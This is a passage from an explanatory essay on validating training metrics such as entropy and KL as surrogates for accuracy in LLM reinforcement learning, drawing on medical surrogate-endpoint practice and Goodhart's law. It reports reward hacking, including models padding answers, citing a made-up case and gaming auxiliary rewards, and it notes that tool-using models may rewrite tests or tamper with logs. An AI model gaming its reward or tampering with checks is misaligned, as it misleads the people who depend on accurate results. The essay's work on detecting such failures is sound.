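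Perhaps because of such cases, Verma advises a team that sees low entropy to save a checkpoint and look more closely, and to stop the run only if rewards have also almost stopped varying and held-out accuracy isn't improving. (Some faults, such as numerical errors that produce invalid values, justify stopping at once.) This seems like a good rule. It would also stop a model that has simply finished learning, but that does little harm. However, it only works for a team that measures held-out accuracy during training. The logs help the team decide when to look more closely, but it still needs that outcome to decide whether to stop.

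Testing an alarm on a few healthy runs wouldn't show that its false-alarm rate is low either. If none of 20 healthy runs sets it off, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At that rate, the example of 1,000 runs would produce 137 false alarms and 18 real ones.

### When the usual metrics look fine

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tried to induce reward hacking to see which metrics would detect it. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length, not for correct answers.

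After training, accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0%, which is chance level, to 7.2%. Most of the fall came from responses without an answer. The share of responses ending with the required yes-or-no line dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The trained model was right in 66% of the about 35 cases where it did answer, but these are too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

Three early checkpoints show what a team would have seen. Sahoo and Shenk measured accuracy at these checkpoints on a smaller set of 84 questions:

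| Step (of 476) | KL | Training reward | Accuracy | Confidence Theater Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50.0% | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44.0% | 0.916 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33.3% | 0.937 |

KL grew nearly eightfold over these steps, but Verma's suggested maximum of about 0.5 is still almost 70 times the value at step 45. Even allowing for differences in how the two teams' software calculates KL, an alarm set at that level would almost certainly not have gone off while the model lost a third of its accuracy.

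The last column is a diagnostic that Sahoo and Shenk designed for this kind of failure. The Confidence Theater Score measures how lawyerly a response looks, on a scale from 0 to 1, using citations, jargon and length, the same three features that raised the reward. In practice, it measured length almost entirely. Their formula adds 0.023 to a raw score for each extra word and only 0.037 for each extra citation, then converts the total to the 0-to-1 scale with a logistic function. During training, the average response gained 86 words but only about half a citation and one jargon term, so length accounts for roughly 97% of the rise in the raw score.

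The average score rose from 0.836 before training to 0.982 after it. By then, nearly all responses had almost the same score, and the few correct ones no longer stood out. Before training, a correct response consisting only of "Answer: Yes" had scored 0.445. The score rose early, while accuracy was falling, but because the reward favored longer responses, it would also have risen in a run where they became both longer and better. The rise therefore mostly showed that training was increasing the reward.

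Another of their checks failed because it tested only whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names that the software found in the trained model's responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Only looking the cases up in a legal database would show whether they exist.

An ordinary log of response length was more helpful. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, close to the limit of 256. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The model therefore wrote until the software cut it off, before it reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk note that the model may also have learned to avoid committing itself, and that testing it with a higher limit would separate the two explanations. They trained with only one seed,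 but the length log made at least part of the cause easy to see. A team could set an alarm on the share of responses that reach the limit with very little effort.

A team that checks answers against the correct labels can still miss this failure if it summarises the results badly. During training, Sahoo and Shenk logged a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, the untrained model got 50% right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. The trained model got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the average fell by only about 0.065, because giving no answer scores 0, which is also the average of one right and one wrong answer.

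The Regret Gap compares gains in the training reward with gains in this true reward. The gap rose during training, but to put the two rewards on the same scale, it assumes that they move together during the first tenth of the run. Accuracy in this run had dropped to 33% by the end of that period, so the baseline already included the failure.

### A falling score and a perfect format

KL also gave no useful warning in a run where Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Autorubric*) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow complicated instructions. A second language model scored each response against a checklist averaging about seven criteria, and that score was the reward.

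The score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25 of 50, and no later checkpoint matched it. The average training score also declined over the last two of the five passes through the data. KL stayed below 0.003 throughout, response format stayed stable, and response length showed no clear trend. A team with only those three metrics would have had no reason to prefer step 25 to step 50.

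This was probably not reward hacking, because training scores fell, and a model that had learned to exploit the judge should have received higher ones. The falling reward curve was the warning, and validation every five steps showed which checkpoint to keep.

It is less clear how much better that checkpoint was than the starting model. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same prompts and judge they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. When they generated new responses and had a different model judge them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, small enough to be due to chance. A validation score from the judge that supplies the reward can reveal a decline, but it is weak evidence of an improvement.

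A high share of correctly formatted responses can mislead. In the legal experiment this share fell, which explained the drop in accuracy, but Verma describes a common failure in which the formatting reward reaches its maximum while measured accuracy stays at zero. The model may have learned to produce the right tags with nothing useful between them. Or it may be answering well while the software that extracts the answers fails to recognize them, for instance because it expects 0.5 and the model writes a fraction. The curves look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the responses.

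Verma's clearest example of reward hacking also looked healthy in the logs. One version of the search agent was trained on a weighted sum of five rewards: for answering correctly, basing the answer on the retrieved text, making few searches, not repeating searches and writing valid commands. The agent could receive the last four even when its answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the total reward rose to about 0.50 and about 88% of answers were grounded in the retrieved text, but held-out accuracy fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. The fall in held-out accuracy was therefore visible about 300 steps before the collapse, while the reward and behavioural metrics still looked encouraging.

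Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers, as it did in the legal experiment. Doubling the limit didn't help, and the run collapsed again around step 1,416. Multiplying the other rewards by a function of correctness, which made them almost zero for wrong answers, fixed the problem. Responses ran into the limit in both experiments, but the main cause differed, so a team alerted by response length would still need to investigate to find out what to fix.

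### Looking inside the models

Researchers have also built detectors specifically for reward hacking. Some examine the numbers inside the reward model or the language model, and others alter the language model's answers to see how the scores change.

**Cluster separation.** *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model that compresses each answer into a summary, keeping only information that predicts people's preferences. Answers with similar summaries lie close together. The researchers found that overoptimised answers tended to lie far from the starting model's.

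The Cluster Separation Index groups the trained model's answers into clusters, multiplies the number of answers in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model, and adds up the results. If a cluster of 90 answers lies at a distance of 0.1 and a cluster of ten at a distance of 5, the index is 9 + 50 = 59, so a small group of strange answers can dominate it. An average such as KL per token could easily hide such a group.

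Miao and colleagues tested the approach with reward models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters across a wide range of datasets, and reported that the outliers coincided with overoptimisation. But the index measures how unfamiliar the answers are, and an answer can be unfamiliar because it is better. The index also depends on what the reward model represents. If the reward model can't distinguish a real court case from an invented one, its summaries of the two will be similar and the index won't separate them.

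*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures **energy loss** in the final layer of the language model being trained. A layer turns one list of numbers into another, and its energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs minus the sum of the absolute values of the outputs. If 3, −2 and 1 go in and 2, −1 and 1 come out, the loss is 6 − 4 = 2. Across several language models and tasks, energy loss increased gradually during reinforcement learning, and an excessive increase accompanied reward hacking.

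Penalising the increase in energy loss during training reduced hacking. That is better evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may have worked by restraining the model in general. The warning sign is an excessive increase, but energy loss rises in ordinary training too, so a team that wants to use it as an alarm has to know how far it rises in healthy runs of its own recipe. A team that penalises energy loss can't also rely on it as an alarm.

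*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) changes features of an answer that shouldn't affect its quality, such as formatting, and checks how much the score changes. Suppose training raises the average score from 6 to 8. If the answers from before and after training both average 5 once they are rewritten in the same plain style, the whole gain came from style.

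This test checks for the scorer's mistakes more directly than entropy or KL can, and it doesn't need correct answers. However, it requires rewrites that don't change the content, and it finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test. In the legal experiment, cutting the padding from the responses would have shown right away that the reward increased with length.

Shihab and colleagues checked their detector against human labels on 1,200 language-model examples. It caught about four in five cases of gaming, and about three in four of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags depends on how common gaming is. If half the examples involved gaming, the detector wrongly flagged about 27% of the others. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, but gaming in only 2% of cases, about 6% of flags would be correct.

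### Unstable training and wrong rewards

Training logs show instability well because the software records the quantities that go wrong in an unstable run. The log will show if the gradient explodes, the rewards stop varying or the responses hit the length limit. A team may still misread these signs or see them too late, but more runs and better thresholds can help.

If the reward is wrong, better thresholds may not help at all. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer A or B, and the answer key marks A as correct. Training raises the probability of A to 0.95. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, KL from the starting model reaches 0.49, the average reward is 0.95 and the reward variance is 0.05. Accuracy is 95% if the key is right and 5% if it is wrong, but all these metrics are the same in both cases, so no alarm based on them could distinguish the two runs.

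Most faulty rewards are only partly wrong, and in those cases logs can sometimes help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts hacks by what the model exploits. In some, the model exaggerates surface features such as length, flattery or formatting, which a team can log if it suspects them in advance. In others, the model replaces the reasoning. A valid proof and a fabricated argument with the same final answer can get the same reward, so someone has to check the argument itself. A model may also learn the particular weaknesses of its judge. If it can use tools, it may rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs, and then the logs can no longer be trusted. Any check against this has to run somewhere the model can't reach.

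Some faults don't appear in training logs because they occur only outside training. Verma describes runs in which the training and evaluation software wrapped prompts in different templates. The share of badly formatted answers was zero in training but high in evaluation. The training log accurately recorded the model's behaviour, but on prompts formatted differently from those it would get in use.

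Detecting a wrong reward therefore requires a separate test of the target property, one that doesn't share the reward's features, judge or answer key. Even a small test can catch a serious failure. In the legal experiment, the number of correct answers on the 84-question test fell from 42 to 28 between steps 15 and 45. That drop is about 2.2 times its standard error, enough to justify pausing the run and testing more questions, and 90% of the training was still to come. Each training step used 32 generated responses, so running the test every 45 steps would have increased the number of responses by about 6%.

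## How could a training metric be validated, and stay valid in use?

Few of the experiments so far had enough recipes, or enough seeds of each, to validate a metric for choosing between recipes. A team that wants to use entropy this way would have to run its own study, which might go as follows:

1. Write down the use, the target property and the class of changes. The team might want to choose among clip limits, batch sizes and learning rates by entropy, with held-out accuracy at step 1,000 as the target property.
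2. Fix the step at which to read the metric, such as step 200.
3. Train several seeds of each changed recipe and several of its control, the same recipe without the change.
4. Subtract the control's averages to estimate each change's effect on entropy and its effect on accuracy.
5. Fit a line through the pairs of effects, and correct for seed noise.
6. Test the line on changes left out of the fit.
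7. Set a threshold for how far a change must move entropy before the team adopts it without measuring accuracy.

### Before the first run

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* gives medical researchers a checklist for planning trials that use surrogates. Researchers should state which outcome the surrogate replaces, which other surrogates they considered, and what evidence supports their choice for this treatment and disease. A training team has another reason to choose its metric, and the step at which to read it, in advance. If it logs three metrics and reads each at ten steps, it has 30 candidates. If all 30 were useless and independent of one another, there would be a 79% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level.

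The training step at which a metric is read matters because the metric can stop changing before accuracy does. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in the first 120 steps of a 200-step run and then hardly changed, while accuracy kept improving. Accuracy also needs to be measured at a fixed step. One seed's accuracy peaked at step 150 and fell 3.3 points by the end, while the other's was highest at the last step. Taking each run's best checkpoint would partly reward recipes whose accuracy fluctuates.

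The class of changes should also specify the team's starting recipe. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), computing a model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the projected plateau in pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model when combined with the paper's other improvements.

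If every change modifies the same base recipe, one set of control runs can serve them all, which nearly halves the compute needed. But chance variation in those runs then shifts every estimated effect by the same amount. This leaves the correlation unchanged but moves the fitted line, and therefore the threshold. A shared control therefore needs many more seeds than each changed recipe does.

### How many seeds?

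Published estimates of seed noise differ widely. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), accuracy averaged over six maths benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points between seeds, and *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.4 to 0.7 points over five benchmarks. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) compared 16 pairs of runs that differed only in the order of the training batches, and the differences in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Those runs may vary more than usual because they covered a single task and trained on a fixed pool of answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones.

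*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, found that accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the recipes tested. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. Across three seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, while the average length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A team has to measure the noise in both the metric and the outcome, because a metric can be repeatable even when the outcome varies widely.

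Two or three seeds of one recipe give a poor estimate of seed noise. If the noise is similar across recipes, the team can pool the variation within each recipe. A wrong estimate can distort the surrogate's R-squared. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, standard errors that were 20% too small made a true R-squared of 0.60 look like 0.34. The release rule then approved 4% of changes instead of 15%, which was on the safe side but wasted most of the surrogate's value.

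### A constructed example

Suppose that true effects on accuracy vary between changes with a standard deviation of 2 points, that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the team trains four seeds of each recipe. These numbers are invented. Noise adds 2²/4 + 2²/4 = 2 to the variance of the estimated effects, so their reliability is

4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67

If the reliability of the effects on entropy is 0.8 and the true R-squared is 0.6, the team will observe

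0.8 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.32

Dividing by the two reliabilities recovers 0.6, as in the chatbot example. The same design would fail with the seed noise of the Greek or batch-order experiments. With a standard deviation of 9.9 points between paired runs, the team would need 49 seeds per recipe to reach a reliability of 0.67. One seed per recipe would give a reliability of 0.89 if the seed noise were 0.5 points.

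The number of changes also limits precision. With 50 changes, the 95% confidence interval for the true R-squared would run from about 0.22 to 1, even if the team knew both reliabilities exactly. With 200 changes, it would run from 0.40 to 0.80. If the team used the runs for 50 changes to test 100 changes with two seeds each instead, the interval would be about as wide as with 50.

If the errors in entropy and accuracy had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R-squared would be about 0.9. To keep correlated errors from biasing the result, the team can split its seeds as product teams split their users. It can estimate the effect on entropy from two of the four seeds and the effect on accuracy from the other two, then swap the halves and average the two covariances.

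Correcting for the error that a metric shares with the outcome is less helpful when a team only wants to pick the best of several metrics. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) compared 69 candidate metrics on 262 product experiments. The metrics that shared the most error with the outcome also tended to agree with it when the two were measured on separate halves of the customers. Removing the shared error therefore made the ranking of metrics worse, though the correction can help when there are enough experiments. To set a threshold, a team does need the corrected size of the relation between the metric and the outcome.

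In the example, suppose that true effects on entropy have a standard deviation of 0.1, that changes which raise entropy tend to raise accuracy, and that the average change affects neither. If the team accepts a 10% risk of adopting a change that doesn't help, it can adopt a change without measuring accuracy when entropy rises by at least 0.15. That covers 9% of changes. By the same reasoning, it can reject another 9%, and it has to measure accuracy for the remaining 82%. Accepting a 20% risk lowers the threshold to 0.10 and the share that needs measuring to 62%. The higher risk may well be sensible, because a bad clip limit is easier to undo than a bad drug approval.

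### Testing the line on new changes

A line that fits 50 changes can still predict the next one badly. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, consider it essential to predict the results of trials that were not used to fit the line. Schultzberg's version of the test plots actual effects on the outcome against predicted effects. If the relation holds, the points scatter around a line through the origin with a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean that the actual gain is half the predicted gain.

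Leaving out changes at random makes the test too easy, because a clip limit of 0.26 will behave much like the 0.24 and 0.28 that remain in the fit. A harder test leaves out every change to the clip limit and predicts their effects from changes to batch size and learning rate. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) ran a similar test across models, applying a fixed rule for predicting accuracy after reinforcement learning to three models that hadn't contributed to the rule. The errors were 1.4, 2.6 and 3.7 points. Those models were trained on the same problems as the original one, which seemed to be important for transferring the rule directly.

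### A precedent: which measurements predict the result of reinforcement learning?

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind, and it covers measurements taken before reinforcement learning begins. Many teams first train a model on worked solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then apply reinforcement learning. Different groups often run the two stages, and the first group tends to hand over its most accurate model. Kang and colleagues tested whether that model is also the best after reinforcement learning.

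They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. Each SFT recipe got at least four reinforcement learning runs, each lasting up to five days. They averaged accuracy over seven maths benchmarks.

Accuracy after SFT was misleading. It accounted for only 43% of the variation in final accuracy among Llama models that differed in how much data they had seen and how often. Repeating the same solutions many times kept raising accuracy before reinforcement learning, but the models then improved less during it. Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect.

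Two other measurements did better. One was loss on held-out solutions, i.e. how improbable the model finds good solutions that it hasn't trained on. It rises when a model has memorised its training data. The other was pass@64. These are the rank correlations with accuracy after reinforcement learning:

| What varied in SFT | Model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and repetition | Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
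| Amount of data and repetition | Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of data | Llama 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of data | Mistral 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss works only when the recipes being compared use the same dataset. Otherwise, part of the difference in loss reflects how closely each dataset resembles the validation solutions.

Kang and colleagues also fitted a line to a random half of the models and used it to predict the results of the other half, repeating this 100 times. In the first row of the table, R-squared was 0.57 for accuracy, 0.88 for held-out loss and 0.87 for pass@64. In the second row, it was only 0.57 for pass@64, although pass@64 had ranked the models well. A metric that ranks recipes correctly may still predict the size of the gain poorly. The random halves also had the weakness described above, since a model trained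 for two passes over the data has similar models in the other half.

For Qwen3, final accuracy was nearly the same whatever the SFT recipe, so there was little difference to predict. Pass@64 also takes a lot of compute, because it needs at least 64 answers per problem. Like Netflix's 14-day data, it measures much the same thing as the outcome, so its success gives little reason to trust entropy or KL.

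Entropy predicted the outcome well in a much smaller study. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) took five checkpoints with different amounts of SFT and trained each with GRPO on three seeds. Entropy at step 10 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the best pass@10 that a run reached, while pass@10 before GRPO had a correlation of −0.54. But the 15 runs cover just five recipes that differ only in the amount of SFT, so that amount, or anything that rises or falls steadily with it, would also correlate with the result.

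Other attempts at validation had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compared low-compute diagnostics from a simulator with the outcomes of 20 training runs, and none of them predicted how often the final model wrote correct code. With 20 runs, a rank correlation below about 0.45 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the study could have missed a moderate relation. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewarded seven models for agreeing with their own most common answer until they collapsed. The models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning. Time to collapse might therefore help a team choose a starting model, but the study didn't test whether a metric can be used to choose a training recipe.

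### Cost, and the use of small models

The constructed example needs 400 runs for 50 changes. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours for each run of an 8-billion-parameter model in their main comparisons. At that rate, the 400 runs would take 6.4 million GPU-hours, about 16 times as many as their whole project. They repeated only their final recipe, three times, and found that the estimated ceiling on accuracy was uncertain by about 0.02. Almost any team would have to use shorter runs or smaller models.

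Short runs can favour the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better with little compute did worse with a lot, and that larger batches learned more slowly but reached higher final performance. For stable recipes, however, a curve fitted to validation accuracy over the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted accuracy over the next 8,000 well. A team could use such forecasts as the target property for some of the changes it tests, provided it lets enough runs finish to check the forecasts.

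The evidence on whether results from small models carry over to larger ones is mixed, and most of it comes from outside reinforcement learning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) ranked nine configurations of a method that learns directly from preferences. The rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.70), and so did those from 4 to 14 billion (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the smaller and the larger group was negative, so a team that tuned settings at 1.7 billion parameters for one of the larger models would have done better to pick at random. A short run of the large model could be a better guide than a run of a model close to it in size.

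Rankings of data seem to transfer better. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), seven data recipes kept roughly the same order from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.82. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models trained with a very low learning rate ranked datasets much as large models did. This method won't help a team that is testing changes to the learning rate itself.

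These studies tested whether the best recipe stays the best. A surrogate instead needs a stable relation between effects on the metric and effects on accuracy. A change could raise both entropy and accuracy in a small model and lower both in a large one, and entropy would have correctly indicated the direction of the accuracy change each time. Nobody seems to have tested whether this relation is stable for entropy, KL or reward variance. A check that takes little compute would be to fit a line relating the two effects on small models, choose ten or so changes with widely spread predicted effects on accuracy, and test those on the large model.

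### What happens when people act on a metric

Even a validated metric can stop working once a team relies on it. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types, which call for different precautions.

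In regressional Goodhart, choosing by an imperfect metric also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with drafting basketball players by height alone. In the constructed example, the best of 20 changes by entropy would typically show a rise of 0.21. A team that equated one standard deviation of entropy with one standard deviation of accuracy would expect a gain of 4.2 points but get 2.6 on average. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest type to handle because the corrected line already predicts the 2.6-point gain.

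Extremal Goodhart happens when the metric reaches values at which its old relation to the outcome no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. The AppWorld results fit this pattern, since raising entropy helped a recipe that had lost most of it and hurt one that had a lot. A team can guard against this by using the line only within the range of entropies in its study.

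Causal Goodhart comes from changing the metric in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them more. A bonus for varied wording could raise entropy this way without making the model try more solutions. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to prefer long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. A new way of moving the metric is therefore a new class of change, even if the metric is the same.

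In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the metric for their own ends. The traditional story is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Developers who adjust a recipe until it just meets the entropy threshold do something similar, usually without meaning to. The model could also be the adversary. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that their curves might not apply to models that could.

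The harm from optimising a metric depends partly on how large the gap between metric and goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when very large gaps are common enough, optimising the metric further can make results on the goal worse. When such gaps are rare, further optimisation may only stop helping. The heavy-tailed reward errors described earlier are an example of very large gaps being common enough to make further optimisation harmful.

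### Holding a metric steady

Controlling a metric hides its relation to the outcome. Suppose that raising entropy by 0.1 raises accuracy by 1 point, and that a controller keeps every run within about 0.005 of an entropy of 0.3. The remaining variation in entropy changes accuracy by about 0.05 points, while random seeds change it by 2 points. Entropy would then account for less than 0.1% of the variation in accuracy, and a team that looked only at its logs might conclude that entropy doesn't matter and switch the controller off.

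The controller's settings may still hold some of the lost information. If it has to apply an ever larger bonus to keep entropy at 0.3, the recipe is pushing entropy down, so the bonus is worth logging. To see how entropy relates to accuracy, the team has to randomly assign different targets, such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, to different runs. The result will apply only to that method of control, since methods that reached similar entropies have produced different accuracies.

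### Stopping runs

Now suppose the team stops every run whose entropy falls below 0.1. It will never learn how accurate those runs would have become. If the team later switches to a starting model that does well at an entropy of 0.05, the rule will keep stopping good runs, and the team will have no records showing that the rule is wrong.

A related problem is that leaving failed runs out of an analysis can bias it. The batch-order experiment was part of a comparison between the usual way of splitting text into tokens and an alternative way of splitting the same text. The researchers had registered a plan to exclude any pair in which the run with the usual tokens finished below 10% accuracy, but then noticed that this would bias the result. Across 18 pairs, that run's accuracy correlated at 0.75 with its lead over the other run, so dropping the low scores would have favoured the usual tokens.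 The alternative had done better in both of the pairs that the rule excluded. The researchers reported all 18. A team validating a metric should likewise keep collapsed runs in the data, and let them finish or at least measure the accuracy of their last checkpoint.

### Random audits

Schultzberg proposes measuring the outcome in a random share of the cases where the rule would allow skipping it. He simulated the chatbot team from the earlier example after it had started to release changes based on eval results alone. Partway through, large eval gains began to come from changes that exploited the eval and helped customers less than before. The share of released changes that failed to help rose to 31%, although the rule was meant to keep it to 10% at most.

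The team was still running A/B tests on changes with middling eval results, but those tests looked almost normal, and a statistical monitor on them detected the problem in 1.7% of simulations. When the team also tested a random 40% of the changes it released, a monitor on those extra tests detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four rounds of releases. Testing a smaller share would also work but take longer.

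A training team that adopts changes because of entropy should audit some of them by running the full accuracy comparison anyway. It should also let a few runs finish, chosen at random from those it would otherwise stop. Suppose the team believes 90% of the runs it stops are bad, and it lets ten of them finish. If four or more turn out well, the belief is probably wrong, because if it were right, that would happen only about 1% of the time.

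Engineers have to choose at random which runs to continue for an audit, because the runs they feel good about won't represent the rest. Audits also improve the estimate of the line's slope, because they add changes with large effects on the metric, which tell us the most about the slope. Some runs shouldn't continue even for an audit, such as one in which a model with access to tools has started tampering with its tests.

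### What to report

Medical journals have published trials based on surrogates for decades, often without saying whether the surrogate was any good. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of the 109 reports that relied on a surrogate discussed its validity. In a review of cancer trials, 52% of the surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less between effects on the surrogate and effects on survival, and only 23% had one of 0.85 or more. The CONSORT checklist, for finished trials, and the SPIRIT one, for planned trials, are meant to bring this into the open. Most of their items have a direct counterpart in training:

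| In a medical trial | In a training study |
|---|---|
| The outcome that the surrogate replaces, and why the researchers used a surrogate | The target property, and what it would have cost to measure |
| Evidence that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome, for this treatment and disease | The slope, R-squared and number of past changes, for this class of changes, model and task |
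| Whether the trial was large enough to show an effect that would predict a benefit | Whether there were enough seeds to show an effect above the threshold |
| Whether the trial could have revealed harms | Which other skills the team tested |
| Plans to verify the result on the outcome, and access to the data | Which runs the team will evaluate in full, and where others can find both sets of effects |

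Both checklists encourage researchers to measure the real outcome even in a trial too small to detect an effect on it, because others can combine the results later. Training teams have the same reason to publish final accuracies alongside their entropy and KL curves, including for recipes that failed. Hardly any team can test 200 changes with several seeds each, but 20 teams could reach that total by testing ten changes each, if they define and measure the metric in the same way. The evidence for disease-free survival as a surrogate endpoint in colon cancer came from this kind of sharing.
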